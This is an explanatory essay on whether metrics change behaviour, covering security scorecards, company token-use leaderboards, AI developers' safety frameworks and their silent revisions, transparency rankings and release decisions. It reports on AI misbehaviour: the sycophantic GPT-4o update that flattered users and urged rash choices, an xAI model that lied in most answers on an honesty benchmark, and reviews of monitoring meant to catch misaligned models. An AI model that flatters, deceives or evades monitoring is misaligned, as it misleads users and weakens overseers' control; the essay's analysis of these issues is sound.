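The OpenSSF Scorecard is an automatic tool that rates open-source packages on security practices such as reviewing code before accepting it. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these ratings predicted the number of reported vulnerabilities in packages from npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python. The models explained only 9 to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

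People look harder for vulnerabilities in popular, well-run packages, so a link between good security practices and more reported vulnerabilities doesn't show that the practices cause vulnerabilities. An abandoned package that nobody has examined may have a low score, no reported vulnerabilities and serious flaws. The number of reports is therefore also a poor measure of security, and Zahan and colleagues suggest refining both the scores and the vulnerability data. For now, a high score is reasonable evidence that a project follows certain practices, but weak evidence that its code is secure.

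### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early 2026, some of the largest technology companies had internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how much they used AI. Use was usually measured in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. The leaderboards measured neither safety nor quality, but they clearly show how people respond when colleagues and managers can see a number that is easy to raise. As with the team that had ten hours a week, useless work scored at least as well as useful work, and few people checked.

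A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses, this would cost about $300 million, though Meta presumably pays less.

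Meta engineers told Gergely Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, that people at the top of the board produced throwaway work, and that many ran AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for little or no result. Microsoft had had a similar board since January. One engineer there, who was worried about job security, described three ways to inflate the count:

- asking an AI model questions that the company's documentation already answered
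- having it build trial versions of features that the engineer never intended to finish
- using an AI agent for jobs that were faster by hand

This engineer only wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top the board. Salesforce showed staff a minimum expected spend, and people there looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored activity on the company's AI coding platform, and some employees had AI agents do pointless tasks to raise their rank. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. That fear may have been justified, because one employee started gaming the leaderboard after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough,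 according to *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

Meta's board closed two days after the press reported on it, and Amazon's was gone by early June. A notice on Meta's board said that its data had leaked, and Meta said that the employee who built it had chosen to take it down. Amazon told staff that its board had achieved its goal of spreading AI use. Neither company's official explanation was that staff had gamed the numbers, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, also told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon has adopted a measure of how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code.

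Microsoft limited the spending. From July 2026 each division had a token budget, and the company made a cheaper model the default, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. ("Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's word for using as many tokens as possible.)

Amazon still considered usage figures useful. In October its engineering leaders told staff that token counts were "deeply flawed" and could do harm as targets, but "correlate well with the outputs that matter" (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The correlation may be real, but busy engineers probably use more of every tool, so it doesn't show that using more tokens makes anyone more productive. It may also weaken if staff think their careers depend on the count.

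The memo's practical advice is better. It advises managers to look at the lightest users to find out why AI isn't helping them, and at the heaviest users to check whether they deliver correspondingly more. It also tells engineers that work that doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", so they can report low use honestly.

### The case for ranking people by tokens

Defenders of the boards say the aim was to get people to experiment, which is partly why Microsoft set up its board. Many programmers did need persuading. DORA's research found that about 30% of developers trusted AI output little or not at all. If the goal is to get people to try a new tool, counting how much they use it measures that directly, and even someone who wastes tokens may learn something. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also defended heavy use, saying his best engineer spent the equivalent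 of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

A list of the top 250 users is an odd way to reach sceptics, though. It covers about 0.3% of Meta's staff, and those competing for a place had clearly adopted AI already. Counting how many people had tried the tool that month would have measured experimentation better, without giving anyone a reason to run an agent all night to raise their ranking.

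Shopify shows that a leaderboard can work if someone checks what people are using their tokens for. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with theirs, which would have made waste embarrassing. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If someone's spending suddenly jumps, the company automatically cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This success story comes mainly from the person who ran the scheme, but the checks are sensible.

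In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, which DORA published in June, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can overcome reluctance to use AI and help a company find skilled users who could teach others. Conaway still thinks the harms are larger, because leaderboards encourage waste, careless acceptance of AI-written code and anxiety about jobs, and can lead people to hide their best methods from colleagues. Much of this rests on press reports and commentary, so it is informed opinion more than research. But DORA is part of Google, which sells AI services, so it has no obvious commercial reason to discourage their use.

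Conaway calls company-wide totals of token use meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests measuring use by team, application or purpose. To judge whether AI is helping, companies should use their existing delivery measures, along with others such as the cost per accepted change and how much code needs rewriting. A team that used many tokens on abandoned projects would then look expensive instead of productive.

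### How long a bad metric can last

The token boards went from fashionable to embarrassing within months. Software teams usually learn quickly when something is wrong, because their failures are frequent and users notice. Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents in which Treadwell addressed staff after a run of serious outages in early 2026. Treadwell told them that safeguards for AI use in coding were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" before changes to the most critical parts of its shop.

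Suppose a software team makes 200 changes a month and 5% of them, or ten, fail. If the true failure rate doubles, the team will see about 20 failures a month. At the old rate, chance would produce that many in only about one month in 300, so the team will soon know that something has changed, regardless of its coverage figure.

If a chemical plant's yearly risk of a disaster doubles from one in 1,000 to one in 500, its chance of going ten years without one falls only from 99% to 98%. Either way, the managers will almost certainly see no disaster, so if they rely on a metric that doesn't measure the danger, they will have no evidence against it. This is why BP's injury rate at Texas City could look reassuring right up to the explosion.

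Frequent failures are only part of the explanation. The token boards also cost money every month, and the people who paid the bill could close them. An empty test costs almost nothing to run, which may help explain why coverage targets have survived years of criticism. Organisations sometimes keep using a metric even after learning that it is poor. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) reports a survey in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the effect of AI by token use, and 57% said that this was ineffective.

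Some software failures also take as long to appear as industrial disasters. A vulnerability can sit in a widely used package for years before anyone finds it, and until then a security score that misses it will look as good as one that works. To test such a score sooner, teams have to look for failures, for example by paying outsiders to attack the software. Plants can do something similar by investigating near misses, but they can't safely cause a major accident as a test.

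## Whether published AI safety commitments and rankings bind developers

An AI developer that publishes its own test scores can choose the tests, so the scores put little pressure on it. A published promise about what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous could put more pressure on it, because outsiders can later check whether it kept the promise. But the promise has to be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether it was broken, and the developer must not change it before it applies.

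### What sixteen companies promised the White House

Fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to search their models for weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them.

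Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, giving a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what it promised. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the others with the rest of the team.

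The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also serve as advertising.

Companies did best on marking or tracing AI-made audio and images, where they averaged 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which was still the highest for any commitment.

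The companies did worst on guarding model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 23% in its detailed results, because the software company Palantir scores zero in one and 100% in the other. The scoring was harsh on signatories that develop few models and so have little to guard. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, the average was about 44%. Some companies may also have withheld details of their security because these could help a thief. But each security measure appeared in at least one company's documents, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

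A zero in this study therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence. It does not show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A point can also mean little where the wording is vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

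The scores can't show whether signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

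### Counting the changes a developer doesn't mention

Safety frameworks are usually more definite than the White House commitments, but developers write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of this rewriting developers disclosed in their own announcements. It compares 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, covering 710 commitments. It defines a commitment as any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

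The coder looks for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions. A change is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. A change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

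The coder then reads the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, and nothing else. A change is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is *partly announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what changed or which way. Otherwise it is *silent*. Some real cases:

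| Change | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced a ban on releasing high-risk models with permission to release them once safeguards reduce the risk | Lists the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft now promises to discuss improving its framework every 12 months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
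| Google DeepMind dropped the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mentions that it "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
| OpenAI turned a promise of access for outside researchers and governments into a discretionary clause on outside testing | Lists 12 changes, none of them this one | Silent |

Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

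lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes, announces 8, partly announces 6 and doesn't announce the other 6. The strict rate counts both the partly announced and the unannounced changes, so it is 12 / 20, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the unannounced changes, so it is 6 / 20, or 30%.

### How often developers weaken commitments, and how often they say so

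Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict count and 30% on the lenient one. For about a third of the changes, then, the developer gave readers only a hint.

Long explanations didn't do much to reduce silent changes. Anthropic used about 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but 67% of the changes were still silent on the strict count. Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate, 48%, for a revision it described in 358 words with six separate items. Eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern, but a list of changes would plausibly inform readers better than an essay.

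The best way to disclose changes is a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu left those five out of the main figures because none of their changes could count as silent. The silence rates also exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, so there was nothing to compare the changes with. If all 88 of xAI's changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% and 43%.

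Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single Meta revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. The 75% figure is more useful to someone who relied on an old commitment, while the 48% figure is a fairer measure of a framework as a whole. Both count every commitment equally, although some matter far more than others.

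Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient count, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the areas they had weakened about as often as those they had strengthened, but they were less likely to say which way the change went when they had weakened a commitment. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that values its image will describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens, but draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions.

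These numbers depend on judgements that nobody has checked independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and all the repeat codings. Zhu, the only person involved in the coding, wrote the rules and settled the disputes. There is no obvious sign that Claude favoured its maker, since Anthropic's two revisions had strict rates of 56% and 67%. But when two other Claude models coded whether a developer had announced a change, their agreement with the final codes was below the level researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions.

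The lenient rate is especially unstable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% if the unit is a section of the framework instead of a single commitment. A reader who relies on developers' announcements will probably miss the substance of roughly half the changes or more. The study doesn't address whether any developer behaved differently after loosening a commitment.

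### Why developers weakened their pledges to pause

The most important promise in these frameworks is that a developer will stop if it can't make a model safe. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In October 2024 it softened this for models that need its third level of safeguards, committing instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put those safeguards in place at once. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

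In its policy, Anthropic still promised to pause training on sufficiently capable models until their security was good enough. In 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with a conditional one. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

This time Anthropic explained itself at length. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", with separate recommendations for the whole industry. It also said it preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. The argument for this is reasonable. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A promise that a company would drop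 under pressure is also worse than a weaker one it would keep, because other people may rely on what the company promises.

Other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI disclosed that it may now adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind takes into account how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

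The reviewers' main worry is that conditional pledges encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose five developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival releases an equally dangerous model without it. If one of them releases such a model, the other four can drop the safeguard too without breaking their promises, so it is only as reliable as the least careful developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, all these offers depend on other well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

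Developers still revised their most demanding promises after publishing them, but publication let outsiders notice and object. The objections seem to have harmed Anthropic little, since its overall grade in the index stayed at C+.

### What a transparency ranking got developers to disclose

Rankings might hold developers to a standard that they can't rewrite themselves. The clearest evidence that a ranking has moved AI companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere have published since 2023. (A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots.) It gives companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

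| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six | New 100 | 40.7 |

In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and spent months discussing the reports with them. Companies could earn points by publishing information they had never published before, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 criteria. These disclosures could account for most of the rise in the average score from 37, since without them the 2024 average might have been as low as 41. This is good evidence that the index influenced companies, because the new information appeared in documents they wrote for it.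 Some companies also set up internal processes to produce the information.

Much of the new information described what companies were already doing. For example, several stated for the first time that they did not use human labour to create training data, and others disclosed how much computing power they used for their main models. A company can earn a point for reporting its energy use without reducing it.

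The fall to 40.7 in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the criteria, with more on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and had added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. However, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the new criteria may explain part of this.

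All five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. New York's mediocre hospitals responded similarly to the state's death rates. If this is right, a ranking can push companies away from the bottom but will rarely make them compete for the top. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more if it wants to.

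### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices as well as disclosure. Its Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June. Each of the seven reviewers graded companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
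|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI's grade may not have fallen, because the institute's text lists the company's score of 2.28 as a C+.

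Only Meta clearly improved. It had published a more detailed safety framework, but other developers had too as European and American legal deadlines approached, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the index. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. None of the three companies with failing grades answered it. Public grading may therefore have the least influence on the companies that most need to improve, although refusing to answer can lower a company's grade.

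The index has weaknesses as a measure of safety. The institute can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still build its models carefully.

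### Separating better practice from better disclosure

A higher score can mean that a company has changed how it works or only that it publishes more. For example, a company that publishes a better whistleblowing policy may gain marks even if its employees are no safer when they speak up. The institute's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

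Researchers who publish an index could test its effect with an experiment. Suppose they track 40 practices at each company, pick 20 at random, and publish results only for those. Two years later, inspectors with access to the companies check all 40. The average share of companies following a practice has risen from 30% to 50% for published practices and from 30% to 42% for unpublished ones. The share for published practices would probably have risen 12 points anyway, so publication added about 8.

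The English ambulance ratings offered a natural version of this comparison, since services got faster on the target that counted most and hardly improved on the others. The comparison would be harder to make with an AI index. Researchers would have to keep companies from learning which unpublished practices they were tracking, and a company that hired more safety staff might improve on both lists. Above all, the inspectors would need access that developers rarely give. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies disclosed, as did the transparency index and, mostly, the institute.

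Testimony from inside a company would be weaker evidence but easier to get. The case for influence would be fairly good if an engineer could point to a safeguard the company built after a bad grade, and to the meeting where managers decided to pay for it. A ranking can also influence companies slowly, through other people. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. The study's interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups suggested that the index helped the campaigners by giving them clear and newsworthy information.

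### What the law requires when a framework changes

European and Californian rules now give safety frameworks some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers that choose to sign it. According to Zhu, signatories must maintain a framework and assess it at least once a year. When they update it, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

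California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer can meet either duty with a general explanation, without listing each changed commitment or saying whether it became stronger or weaker. Zhu proposes requiring both, and a redline showing the edits would largely meet that requirement. The strict silence rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign in them that having to justify changes has made developers' accounts more complete.

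A detailed changelog is of limited use if readers can't compare it with the earlier versions. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check its account of what changed.

### How the Federal Trade Commission is using its powers

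The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, may be able to enforce some of developers' voluntary promises. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, so a false claim about a product's safety can be illegal even if no rule required the company to make any claim.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The day before, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC.

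On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

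With records of both safeguards and marketing, the FTC could compare what the companies told the public with what they did, a comparison no ranking has been able to make. But the FTC has not accused either company of anything. The reports don't identify the conduct it is examining, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers the published safety frameworks.

Legal action against deceptive claims could also lead developers to promise less. A company that says "we will test every model before release" takes much more legal risk than one that says it "aims to test models where appropriate." Fear of lawsuits apparently led some New York employers to withhold their hiring-software audits. California requires large AI developers to publish a framework, which makes it harder for them to stay silent, but they can still make its wording vaguer.

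## Whether evaluation results have altered AI release decisions

The most direct evidence that a metric affects an AI developer's decisions is a test result that stopped, delayed or changed a release. Few such cases are public, and most of those have more than one plausible explanation.

### A flattering model that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

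OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests generally produced good results before the launch. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. But some expert staff who chatted with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

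OpenAI relied on the metrics in deciding to release the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The metrics influenced the decision for the worse, much as BP's executives took false reassurance from the injury rate at Texas City.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a training reward. OpenAI believes this reward helped make the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

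OpenAI's account also reveals which tests could stop a launch. Safety tests could, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block releases. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to experts' impressions. (Its 2026 deployment simulation is a later attempt to forecast misbehaviour before release.)

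OpenAI decided on the withdrawal after two days of watching how people used the model and what they said about it, not because of a pre-launch metric. It is plausible that the company changed its launch process, since it had just embarrassed itself in front of its customers, but the evidence is OpenAI's own description. Outsiders could confirm that the new rules matter if OpenAI disclosed a launch that the rules had blocked.

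### A model that Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-known case of a developer holding back a model because of its capabilities. Tests had shown that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

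Anthropic said when it announced the model that the restriction did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Managers therefore seem to have used their own judgement in responding to the test results, rather than following an if-then commitment published beforehand.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restricting the model. A very large model is expensive to run, so the company may have lacked the computing power for a general release, and calling a model too capable to release is good advertising. But a shortage of computing power would not by itself explain why Anthropic favoured organisations that could repair important software. That choice matched the danger the tests had found, which makes the restriction better evidence that the tests influenced the decision than a simple delay would be.

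### Disputes over what a framework requires

A developer's promise to act on a test result has little force if the developer can decide afterwards that the promise didn't apply. Google was accused of doing this in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. On 12 February Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

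The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher gives the group's account of the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run further safety tests and that these had shown the model was safe to release.

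A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document much like a system card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which the timing suggests but doesn't prove. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

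Google may still have kept its promise. The clause that Gallagher quotes requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them, so additional private tests could have satisfied it. The jump from 31.1% also exaggerates the effect of the update, because the previous version of Deep Think, which also had extra time to reason, is a fairer baseline. And a high score on abstract puzzles is a reason to test whether a model is dangerous, but doesn't show that it is. Still, the public could not check the tests that Google cited or find out whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

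A published numerical limit did not stop xAI from releasing a model that scored above it. In August 2025 the company published a framework that, according to Gallagher, barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that honesty is more important in a coding model, because models that carry out tasks on their own may pose a greater risk of escaping human control.

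xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) A score just inside the limit recalls the pile-up of ambulance times just under 8 minutes. With one model, though, nobody can tell whether xAI worked to reduce lying, tuned the model to the test or got lucky.

An evaluation result apparently led OpenAI to take some action on GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, but the company decided how much. The model was the first that OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, and the company said it was activating the associated safeguards. Critics argued that the classification also required safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not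 appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the extra safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for.

When stricter rules attach serious consequences to a test result, they give the company that runs the test a reason to want a particular answer, much as bonuses give factory workers a reason not to report sprains. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have meant a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

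### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

An independent reviewer can check those judgements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models, as of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

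The reason a model's risk is low matters for the next release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, safeguards stop half of such attempts, and the model can carry out only one in 1,000 of the rest. The yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 200,000. If the next model could carry out half of the attempts that got past the same safeguards, the risk would be one in 400. Safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce it to one in 20,000. A developer that released the first model without trouble would have learned very little about whether it could safely release the second.

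Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, since they might help someone evade the monitoring, but here the redactions also made the published evidence look better than the full record.

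The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

METR then had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The review covered the danger that AI models might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had judged they had not. Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether its own models had crossed it, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report.

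### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic needed the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

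No published metric appears to have triggered the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", but cited no score or threshold to explain the decision. He also said no incident had prompted it. The framework probably didn't trigger it either, because Anthropic had by then limited its promise to delay development to cases where it had a significant lead, and Amodei described a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

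METR's criticisms could have contributed to the decision, because they appeared in the weeks before the announcement and concerned some of the same weaknesses, but so could many other things. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The decision looks more like a response to pressure on Anthropic's reputation than to a metric. Amodei had also been arguing for a slower pace since September, so it may have followed from his stated views.

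Sceptics suspected that the delay was for show. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the delay would cost the company much.

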